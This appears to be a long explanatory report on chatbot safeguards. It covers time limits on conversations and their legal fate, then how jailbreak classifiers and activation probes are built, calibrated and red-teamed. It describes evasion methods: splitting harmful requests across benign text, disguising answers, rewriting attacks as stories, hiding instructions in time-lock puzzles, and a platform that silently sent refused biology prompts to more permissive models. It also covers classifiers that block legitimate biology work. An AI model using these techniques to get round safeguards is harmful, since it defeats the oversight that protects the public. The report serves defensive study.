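| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

OpenAI didn't publish the rates these improvements started from, so it's hard to tell how large they are. If "50%" is a relative gain, a model that responded safely in 60% of cases would now do so in 90%, while one that started at 30% would reach only 45%. The cases were also deliberately hard, so the figures don't show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary long conversations. Nor do they show how performance changes with length, which an operator would need to know to choose a turn cap.

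In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy is the greater concern because a mistaken note can affect conversations unrelated to the original misunderstanding. In everyday chats, testers showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries.

The case for a hard cap on these grounds is weak. A cap would interrupt every long conversation to prevent failures in a few, and the user could bring the same problem to a new conversation. An operator that can't build safety summaries or something similar could still reasonably use restarts if it tests its model at several conversation lengths and sets the limit below the length where performance drops.

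### Long use and dependence

People who use chatbots most tend to report more problems. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. Participants who spent more time with it each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

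The researchers randomised whether people used text or one of two kinds of voice, and whether they talked about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. Participants chose how long to talk beyond a short daily minimum, so the link between time and loneliness is a correlation, even though the study was a randomised trial. Long use might make people lonely, lonely people might use chatbots more, or something else, such as losing a job, might cause both.

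There is experimental evidence that chatting can help, at least briefly. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues found that a short conversation with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. They also found daily reductions over a week. This doesn't contradict the MIT result, because a companion could relieve loneliness in the short term and still be harmful over a year, and a week is too short to tell.

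Another difficulty with a general time limit is that it would mostly stop people who were working, studying or writing. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) analysed millions of conversations automatically and surveyed more than 4,000 users. It found that emotional conversations were rare overall and that a small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of them.

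To find out whether a cap helps, a company would have to assign it to users at random and then measure their loneliness, sleep and time with other people months later. Time in the app would be a bad outcome measure because a cap reduces it almost by definition. The company would also have to ask participants about their use of other chatbots, in case they had switched to those.

### What limits on gaming achieved

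China has already tried strict time limits on another absorbing product, online games. In 2019, it limited minors to 90 minutes of play a day, or three hours on public holidays, and banned play between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In 2021, it cut this to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., and only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (2023), Zendle, Flick and colleagues tested the 2019 rule using more than 7 billion hours of play from over 2 billion accounts in China, supplied by the game software company Unity. They compared rates of heavy gaming before and after the rule, defining heavy gaming as more than four hours a day on at least six days a week. Accounts were 1.14 times as likely to play heavily in a given week after the rule. The researchers had decided in advance to treat only a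 doubling or halving as meaningful, so they read this as no real change. An analysis of the 2021 rule gave a similar result. The findings cover only one segment of the industry.

The study's main weakness is that its data didn't include players' ages. Suppose minors held a tenth of the accounts and were as likely as adults to play heavily. If the rule halved heavy gaming among them, the overall rate would fall by only 5%, far less than the smallest change the researchers had decided to count. The study is therefore good evidence against a large fall in heavy gaming overall, but it can't rule out a substantial effect on children.

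China's games industry association reported in 2022 that more than 75% of minors were playing for less than three hours a week, which suggests the rule worked. But the association had an interest in reporting success, and time children spend on a parent's account is easy to miss.

South Korea's "shutdown law" allows a better comparison because its age limit fell within the teenage years. From November 2011, it barred children under 16 from online games between midnight and 6 a.m. *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use, Internet Addiction, and Sleeping Hours in Korean Adolescents* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2018) used a national survey from 2011 to 2015 to compare changes among adolescents young enough to be covered by the law with changes among those just too old. This method, called difference in differences, removes trends that affect both groups equally, such as the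 spread of smartphones. The paper found that internet use fell slightly more in the younger group in 2012 but rose again in later years, and that the law made no practical difference to internet addiction or sleep. South Korea abolished the law at the start of 2022.

The method would miss effects on the older group, for example if 16-year-olds stopped playing at midnight because their younger friends had gone. The law also did not cover most mobile games, just as children were moving to phones. This gap is probably the most useful lesson for chatbots, since a limit on companion apps leaves general assistants available, and many of those will play a character if asked.

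Other features of chatbots make the results harder to transfer. Many games need other players online at the same time, so a rule that also logs off a child's friends can help the child to stop. People can use a chatbot alone at any hour. But a companion remembers its user, and someone attached to one particular character may not want to start again elsewhere. It is hard to say which effect would be stronger. The reminders that most chatbot laws require are also much weaker than either country's gaming rule, so there is little reason to expect them to do more.

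### Getting around a limit, and being cut off by one

The simplest way around a time limit is to open a second account. A minor can also give a false age when signing up, borrow a parent's account or move to another service. None of this takes technical skill. Limits on bulk sign-ups won't help, because the user needs only one or two extra accounts, while someone copying a model needs many.

Rules sometimes leave ways around a time limit. A Virginia law on social media limited children under 16 to one hour a day "per service or application", so a child with five apps would have five hours. Counting time across companies would close this gap, but competitors would have to share records of what each child did, which seems at odds with protecting children. A parent can instead set a limit on the phone itself, which can cover every app without sharing records between companies.

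Checking ages makes it harder to evade the limits with a false birthday, but it means collecting more data from everyone, including adults. MultiState notes that some states avoid the issue by applying their protections to every user. That works well for a reminder, which an adult can quickly dismiss, but a hard cap for everyone would be much harder to justify.

The more serious risk is that a hard cap cuts off someone in distress. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. On a service with a million weekly users, that would be 1,500 people. If a cap stopped 5% of all users each week, and these people were as likely as others to reach it, it would cut off 75 of them. The real number could be higher, because someone who can't sleep and has nobody else to talk to may well have long conversations.

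China's regulators seem to have noticed something like this problem. The December draft would have required providers to restrict or end the service for a user who presented a major safety risk. In the final measures, this duty applies when the service itself presents the risk. If a user is clearly in danger of suicide, the provider must intervene to help and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The draft would also have required a human to take over the conversation when a user explicitly raised suicide or self-harm, but this requirement is not in the final measures.

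An operator could suspend its time limit whenever a classifier detects a crisis. The limit would then depend on content, and users might learn to mention suicide to get more time. These drawbacks seem acceptable, since giving extra time to someone who isn't in crisis does far less harm than cutting off someone who is suicidal. An operator that doesn't want to read messages can still warn all users ten minutes before the limit, let them finish the exchange, and show them a crisis line when it ends the conversation.

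### Time limits in US courts

Companies can limit conversations on their own services fairly freely, because the First Amendment restricts the government, not private firms. Whether a limit set by law would survive a First Amendment challenge depends partly on which of two tests a court applies.

- A content-neutral law has to pass intermediate scrutiny. It must advance an important government interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.
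- A content-based law, which treats speech differently according to its subject or message, has to pass strict scrutiny. It must use the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest, and few laws succeed.

A time limit can be content-based if it exempts services because of what they carry. When NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, challenged Virginia's one-hour limit, the state's attorney general argued that the limit was content-neutral because it was the same whatever people talked about. In the Eastern District of Virginia's *NetChoice v. Jones* (2026), decided on February 27, Judge Patricia Tolliver Giles found the law content-based because it exempted interactive games and services consisting mainly of news, sports, entertainment or online shopping. The law also favoured material chosen by a provider over material from users. For example, a child could watch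 a long religious programme on a streaming service but not a church service of the same length on YouTube.

A content-blind time limit can still be content-based in law, because a judge looks at which services it applies to as well as what the timer measures.

Giles accepted that protecting children was a compelling interest but found that Virginia had less restrictive options, such as helping parents use existing controls. She thought the law would probably fail the milder test too, because it made adults prove their age before they could speak or read freely, and it exempted games although the World Health Organization recognises gaming disorder. She also objected to the default limit, reasoning that a state may enforce a limit that a parent has set but can't impose one and leave parents to remove it. A law that required companies to offer parents a timer would avoid this last objection.

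The order blocking Virginia's law on social media time limits is preliminary. On August 24, a divided appeals court refused to lift it, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Rejects Virginia Bid To Enforce Social Media Time Limits* (2026). Law360's *4th Circ. Judge Sees 'Big Brother' In Va. Social Media Limits* reports that at a hearing in October, one Fourth Circuit judge said the law had a "big brother atmosphere" and suggested he would uphold the block.

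Other appeals courts have been more favorable to laws protecting minors online, though these laws restrict accounts and don't set time limits. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (June 2026), the Sixth Circuit upheld an Ohio law requiring parental consent. According to internetcases, a legal blog, the court treated the law as content-based but found it narrow enough to survive strict scrutiny. Each of the three judges wrote a separate opinion, one of them a dissent, so it is unclear how much of that reasoning later courts will follow.

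The Eleventh Circuit ruled for Georgia on October 15 without deciding whether its law was constitutional in every use. NetChoice had asked the court to strike down the whole law but discussed only some of the sites it covers. Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law Restricting Under-16-Year-Old Social Media* (2026) quotes the court's view that a challenger must address the full range of a law's applications. Giles had not required this in Virginia because she read the challenge as claiming that the law's exemptions made every application invalid. If the Fourth Circuit follows the Eleventh Circuit's approach, Virginia could win without any court deciding that a one-hour limit is constitutional. The Eleventh Circuit also found a Florida law aimed at platforms with "addictive features" likely constitutional, according to MediaPost's *Florida Social Media Restrictions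 Likely Constitutional, Court Rules* (2026).

Chatbot cases, unlike social media cases, raise the question of whether a model's output counts as speech. In an early ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined in May 2025 to hold that it does. Users' own messages are easier to recognise as speech, so a time limit would probably face a First Amendment challenge even if courts decided that a model's output isn't speech.

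A state that wanted to limit time on companion chatbots would have to define them. MultiState reports that several states define them partly by whether the chatbot asks unprompted personal or emotional questions, and that most exempt customer service, productivity tools and chatbots inside video games. A court following Giles might well call those distinctions content-based. Laws that only require reminders let people keep talking, but they force companies to display a message. Courts judge that requirement under separate rules on compelled speech.

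## Building and calibrating a content classifier

Building a classifier takes more work than setting a timer, which needs only a number. Developers have to describe what counts as harmful, produce thousands of examples, decide how much of a conversation the classifier will read, and choose the score at which it intervenes. The best-documented case is a system that guards Anthropic's Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) introduced the system, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that needs less computation. Both accounts come from Anthropic.

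### Writing the rules

The "constitution" is a list, in ordinary language, of what the classifier should allow and block. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

Cybersecurity is harder, because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. For its Fable 5 model, Anthropic sorted cyber requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
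| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
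| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

Some of these boundaries depend on facts outside the wording of a request. Whether breaking into a network is a legitimate test depends on who is asking and who authorised it. Whether Fable 5 should look for a certain flaw depends on what other companies' models can find, so the right answer can change when a competitor releases a new model.

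Better rules can greatly reduce how often a classifier blocks harmless requests. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions, and a less capable model answered them instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company then rewrote the constitution to specify in detail which harmless uses to allow, asked experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked, so professional biologists still can't use Fable 5 for much of their work. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but gives no figure for how much it misses.

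### Generating the training examples

Real requests for help with weapons are rare, so Anthropic has Claude invent them. The process works roughly as follows:

1. Claude writes prompts and answers for every allowed and forbidden category in the constitution.
2. Anthropic varies them by translating them into other languages and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A contractor supplies a fixed set of harmless queries, to discourage the classifier from blocking too much.
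4. The classifier trains on all of these, with labels that say which are harmful.

In Anthropic's 2025 test with 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against Claude without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded against Claude with them. However, such a test mostly measures resistance to attacks that are already known.

The harmless examples need as much care as the harmful ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes similar work at Google DeepMind on requests for help with cyberattacks. The training data includes "hard negatives", harmless requests that look like attacks, such as a question about how hackers got into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. Without such examples, a classifier could score well by flagging anything that mentions a breach. The data also includes long conversations about security that seem to be leading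 to a harmful request but never reach one.

### Prompt, answer or both

Anthropic's first system had one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. Testers found two general ways around it. They could scatter pieces of a harmful request through a harmless text, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only to someone who had seen the prompt. Both methods worked because each classifier checked only half of the exchange.

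The successor uses an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then, while the model is writing its answer, checks the answer in batches together with the prompt. It can therefore stop an answer before it is finished. Anthropic's version cost about 50% more to run than the two older classifiers because a larger model now had to read the answers.

An attacker who disguises a request to get past the classifier may also get a worse answer. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, where it normally scores 74.2%. Its score fell to 32.3% with one disguising technique and to 49% with another. But they point out that the gap between the two suggests attackers could find other techniques that do less damage.

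A classifier for an agent needs to see more than the prompt and the answer. Anthropic says the classifiers on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 check everything the model reads, including files, memory and web search results. This makes it harder to hide a request in an attachment, but it also lets text the user never wrote trigger a block.

### Reading the model's activations

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of activations, which the model normally uses once and discards. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers and turns it into a probability:

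p = σ(w · ψ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here ψ is the list of activations at the current token, w is a list with one weight for each activation, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. Training finds good values for w and b.

Suppose a probe used only two activations, with weights 2 and 1, and b was −4. If the activations are 1.5 and −0.5, the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 4 = −1.5 and the probability is about 18%. If the first activation rises to 3, the sum is 1.5 and the probability is about 82%. A real probe does the same with many thousands of activations.

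A probe adds little computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

A probe has to score every token, but each training label covers a whole exchange, so a harmless opening is labeled "harmful" if the harmful part comes at the end. Cunningham and colleagues solve this by weighting each token in proportion to e^z, where z is the probe's raw score at that token. A token with a score of 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3, so scoring the opening as harmless adds almost nothing to the training loss. They also average the scores over 16 tokens in training so that a single odd word can't trigger a block.

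On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the best probe let through roughly 1.4% of attacks. It did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The two tended to make different mistakes, and averaging their scores worked better than using either alone.

Google DeepMind's results show that a probe's performance depends heavily on its design. The simplest probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so a short harmful request barely changes the result when it is surrounded by a million tokens of ordinary code. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected averages over 10 tokens at a time and takes the highest average. The table compares both probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to act as a classifier.

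| | Simple averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Attacks missed in short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks missed in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks missed after another model rewrote them as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

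Taking the highest score can also perform badly on very long prompts, because they offer many chances for a false alarm. One of the other designs flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker who can trick a model's output will find it much harder to manipulate its internal state. The Google results support this for known jailbreaks but not for the rewritten attacks, where the selected probe missed twice as many as Flash did. The two companies tested different kinds of harm, so the Google results don't settle the question for weapons, but they are a good reason not to rely on a probe alone.

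### A cheap check before an expensive one

A cascade runs a classifier that uses little compute on everything, and a more compute-intensive one only on what the first flags. The first classifier can then raise many false alarms without bothering users, since the second clears most of them.

In Anthropic's first cascade, the first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as the second-stage classifier and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, less than half of what running the second stage on every exchange would use. The first stage accounts for about 77% of the cascade's compute, so it was the obvious part to replace.

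The production system replaces it with a probe, which passes on about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The new system uses about 3.5% as much compute as the original pair of classifiers from 2025. The original pair added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, so the new system should add about 0.8%, which is consistent with Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1% for Opus 4.

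In Google's cascade, the probe alone allows or blocks requests in clear cases. Only uncertain cases, around 8% of the total, go to the larger model, Flash. The combination made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars are wide.

OpenAI has used a different first check for biology, a fast classifier that only detects the topic. This is probably easier to build, but it sends all biology questions, including students' homework, to the more compute-intensive classifier. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also added classifiers that read activations, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). All three companies therefore use some version of the same design.

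### Setting the threshold

To set a classifier's threshold, an operator scores ordinary conversations and chooses what share of them the classifier would refuse. For its tests, Anthropic used WildChat, a public collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT, and chose a share of 0.1%, which puts the threshold at roughly the thousandth-highest score.

This method fixes how much the classifier will refuse and leaves open how many attacks it will miss. Kramár and colleagues instead minimise a weighted average of the errors. Flagging ordinary traffic has a weight of 50, missing an attack 5, and flagging a harmless request that resembles an attack 2. With only the first two kinds of error, the calculation is

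loss = (50 × false positive rate + 5 × miss rate) / 55

Suppose one threshold flags 0.2% of ordinary requests and misses 20% of attacks, while a lower one flags 1.5% and misses 10%. The weighted losses are 2.0% and about 2.3%, so the first threshold is better even though it misses twice as many attacks. This trade-off can make sense because attacks are very rare compared with ordinary requests. The weights are a judgement about how much each error matters, and an operator worried about biological weapons could reasonably choose very different ones.

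Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the classifier blocks even though they are probably harmless, and says the company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The margin gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that only slightly shifts the classifier's boundary unlocks only these probably harmless requests.

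### Running silently before enforcing

Test conversations never quite match a company's own traffic. Anthropic's earlier systems, calibrated to a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of production traffic. The last step before enforcement is therefore a shadow deployment, in which the classifier scores live conversations without blocking any.

Anthropic ran the production system this way on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The system would have refused 0.05% of requests, which Anthropic reports as an 87% drop from the 2025 system's 0.38%.

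That comparison overstates the improvement. The 0.38% was an estimated increase in refusals, about 19 extra in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and wasn't statistically significant. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older system, it refused 0.073% of production traffic. The production system's rate is about a third lower than that. It refuses slightly more than the exchange classifier (0.038%) or the first cascade (0.036%), and its main advantage over them is that it uses less compute. None of these figures measures how many of the refused requests were harmless, which is what matters to users.

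The operator also has to decide what happens after a flag. Fable 5 passes a flagged request to a less capable model, so a student with an innocent question still gets an answer. Anthropic at first hid its safeguards on requests about developing advanced language models. According to a company statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, hidden safeguards can be narrower and cause fewer false positives, because visible ones have to withstand people probing them. Anthropic later made the hidden safeguards visible and called its original choice "the wrong tradeoff".

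### How hard the classifiers were to break

Anthropic tested four versions by paying outsiders to attack them. Participants received eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and tried to find one strategy that would get detailed answers to all of them. Language models graded each answer against a checklist. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many checklist points as an unguarded model's answer. An attack that succeeded on at least six of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability. The maximum reward was between $25,000 and $35,000.

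| System | Model it guarded | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per thousand attempts | Relative running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 150 |
| First cascade | Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 28 |
| Production system with probe | Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5 |

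The ranking is less certain than the rates make it look, because the counts are small. If the oldest and newest systems were equally hard to break, the newest would still have at most one of their 14 combined vulnerabilities about 15% of the time. The evidence that reading both sides helps is stronger. The three systems that do so had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for the one that doesn't, and chance would produce a split that favourable less than 5% of the time. Both calculations assume that the attempts were independent, but they weren't, because one person could send thousands.

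For the two later systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward and gave participants sample questions with the grading checklists. These changes probably made the attackers more effective, so the later systems may be better than the table suggests. But participants made the fewest attempts against the production system, working about 1,736 hours in total.

Anthropic says nobody found a universal jailbreak of the production system, but this relies on a strict definition, under which an attack must get the system to answer all eight questions in enough detail. The one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, got it to answer at least six. Cunningham and colleagues themselves define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of questions, and by that definition someone found one.

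They also acknowledge in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty programme used substantial effort and automated tools to find universal jailbreaks of the first cascade, although no bounty participant had answered all eight questions. A bounty therefore measures what its participants can do for the money on offer, and a well-funded attacker may do better.

An earlier public contest had a similar result. In February 2025, 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours attacking the first-generation system. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four people then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The contest was easier than a real attack in some ways, since participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic neither updated the classifiers during the week nor acted against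 people who kept triggering them.

During development, Anthropic found that some weaknesses came from ordinary software bugs rather than misclassification. For example, a configuration mistake that kept a classifier from working properly could act as a jailbreak. Testing the classifier alone would miss these bugs, so the company recommends testing the complete system.

### What government testers and other companies found

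Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) works with several AI companies to test safeguards. Davies (2025), who leads its red team, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the team has broken every system it has tried. But breaking them is getting harder. The team broke one model in about 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, but needed more than seven hours to break another model released six months later.

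Davies attributes the improvement to targeted work, including separate classifiers, rather than to smarter models. In a competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. The protection is also narrow. One model resisted attacks for about five hours on biological misuse but only about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects.

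The results from 2026 are no more comforting:

- In February, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.
- In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.
- The institute found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber question OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

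Hours of human effort will become a less useful measure as attacks are automated, because a computer can make attempts continuously. Companies are also automating their own searches. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours looking for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, or about a month on a thousand chips. It also trained the model's successor, Astra, to resist jailbreaks itself. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Google DeepMind reports that its own probes did little to reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

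Fixing one weakness in a classifier can make it flag more harmless requests. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite safeguards meant to stop it from looking for them. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. The company then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

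The episode also shows why a count of jailbreaks is a poor measure of danger. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws. It has since drafted a severity scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale is based on how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find.

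### A theorem about fast filters

Since testers keep finding ways through, it is natural to ask whether a good enough filter could exist at all. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models it can't. Their main theorem concerns filters that read prompts, and it makes four assumptions:

- The filter runs much faster than the model.
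- Its designers can send prompts to the model and study the answers, but the filter has no access to the model's internals.
- There are many different innocent prompts, and the filter has to accept nearly all of them.
- Time-lock puzzles exist.

A time-lock puzzle hides a message so that anyone can open it, but only after a fixed amount of computation that extra computers can't speed up. The classic version uses repeated squaring. Its maker multiplies two large prime numbers, p and q, to get n, picks a starting number r, and locks the message with

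r^(2^t) mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Someone who doesn't know p and q has to square r, take the remainder, and repeat this t times. The maker can take a shortcut by first reducing the exponent 2^t to its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

For example, if p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, then n is 77 and the solver needs ten squarings to reach the answer, 16. The maker computes 2^10 = 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and then gets 2^4 = 16 directly. In a real puzzle, the primes have hundreds of digits and t can be in the billions.

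The proof uses such a puzzle to hide a harmful instruction inside a prompt. The puzzle looks like random digits to anyone who hasn't solved it, and an attacker can encode random digits in the word choices of an innocent-looking text. The proof then constructs a model that extracts the digits, does the squarings and follows the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one, however much training data it has.

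This proves only that such a model exists. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model is contrived, and nobody has shown that Claude or Gemini behaves like it, so the theorem can't predict what share of real attacks a classifier will miss. They respond that contrived weaknesses in cryptography often become real, and cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts through a flaw that experts had considered theoretical. That is a fair reason for caution. The theorem also doesn't apply to a filter as powerful as the model, such as one copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash checking prompts for another. In practice, the theorem means that no company can promise that a small external prompt filter will protect every possible model.

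A second theorem covers filters that also read the answer, even if they run longer than the model. But it applies where harm is hard to recognise, as with a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. Ball and colleagues accept that filtering outputs is easy when harm is easy to recognise. Plain instructions for making a nerve agent are probably much closer to that case.

The main theorem doesn't apply to a probe, at least formally, because it assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals, which a probe reads. A probe also doesn't have to match the model's speed, because in the construction the model has to unlock the instruction before following it, and a probe that reads the activations at that point can use the computation the model has already done.

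However, this only means that the proof doesn't cover probes. A linear probe computes only a weighted sum, and a model built to defeat it could presumably store the instruction in a form that no weighted sum can detect. For models in use, the experiments are a better guide than the theorem. In Google's experiments, the selected probe missed 42.5% of the rewritten attacks.

### Attackers who switch to another model

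A classifier can make someone give up even if it is possible to break. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy the cyber skills of leading American models before releasing its GLM 5.3 model. It started with Fable 5 but eventually gave up because the safeguards interfered so much. Its employees moved to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. They used the other company's model to solve hacking exercises and Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the results.

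This was a success for Anthropic, since Zhipu didn't get what it wanted from Fable 5. The benefit to everyone else depends on how capable the other company's model was at hacking. If it was nearly as capable as Fable 5, the classifier mostly changed where Zhipu got its training data.

Users blocked by a classifier sometimes have only much weaker models to turn to. A researcher who was planning to adapt a dangerous bird flu virus to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's classifiers blocked such work on its stronger models, so the researcher used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which lacked expert-level skill in biology. Anthropic estimates that the researcher got mostly clerical help.

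The platform behind the chikungunya grant application switched between models automatically. Its developers set it up to send more permissive models the biology prompts that Claude would refuse, and wrote a test that failed if such a prompt reached Claude. The researchers using the platform didn't need to know how to jailbreak a model, or even which model had refused them. Anthropic doesn't say how useful the other models' answers were.

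## Estimating how many legitimate users are stopped

People with harmless purposes also switch models when a classifier blocks them, and they probably far outnumber the attackers. The number of them a safeguard stops depends on its false positive rate and on how much they use the service. The share of its triggers that are correct also depends on the base rate of attacks.

### From an error rate to a number of people

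Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which one in 100,000 is harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless ones. These numbers are illustrative, though Cunningham and colleagues found that their production system would refuse 0.05% of all traffic.

1. There are 100 harmful exchanges, and the classifier flags 95 of them.
2. There are 9,999,900 harmless exchanges, and the classifier flags about 5,000 of them.
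3. Of the 5,095 flags, 95 are right, which is 1.9%.

Bayes' rule gives the same result in one line. If b is the base rate, c the share of harmful cases caught and f the false positive rate, then

share of flags that are right = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

The classifier wrongly flags only one harmless exchange in 2,000, but there are about 100,000 harmless exchanges for every harmful one, so most of its flags are wrong. Catching all the harmful exchanges would raise the share of correct flags to only 2.0%, and halving the false positive rate would raise it to 3.7%. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000.

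The base rate makes a bigger difference, and operators usually have to guess it.

| Harmful exchanges | True flags a day | False flags a day | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,500 | 4,995 | 66% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 950 | 5,000 | 16% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9.5 | 5,000 | 0.2% |

The number of false flags barely changes from row to row, so an operator can estimate how many harmless exchanges it stops without knowing how many attackers it has. If harm is rare enough, the total number of flags is a good estimate.

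Whether 5,000 false flags are too many depends on what a flag does. That many may be acceptable to catch 95 requests about weapons if each flag only makes an answer slightly worse, but not if each flag closes an account.

The base rate also varies with the kind of request. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging requests partly by how often legitimate users make them. Many developers ask a model to check their own code for common flaws. Very few need to download every file with "password" in its name from a company's cloud storage and then delete the logs, so a flag on that request is much more likely to be right. The framework relies on experts' estimates of these frequencies, not measurements.

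### Counting flags before acting

Since most single flags are wrong, an operator might wait for several before acting against an account. Suppose the 10 million exchanges come from 100,000 accounts with 100 exchanges each. The chance that an innocent account gets at least one false flag is

1 − 0.9995^100 ≈ 4.9%

That is about 4,900 accounts. An account's chance of getting three or more false flags is about 0.002%, which works out to about two accounts. If the 100 harmful exchanges come from ten accounts with ten each, all ten will almost certainly get at least three flags. A three-flag rule would select those ten harmful accounts and two innocent ones, so about 83% of the accounts it selected would be harmful.

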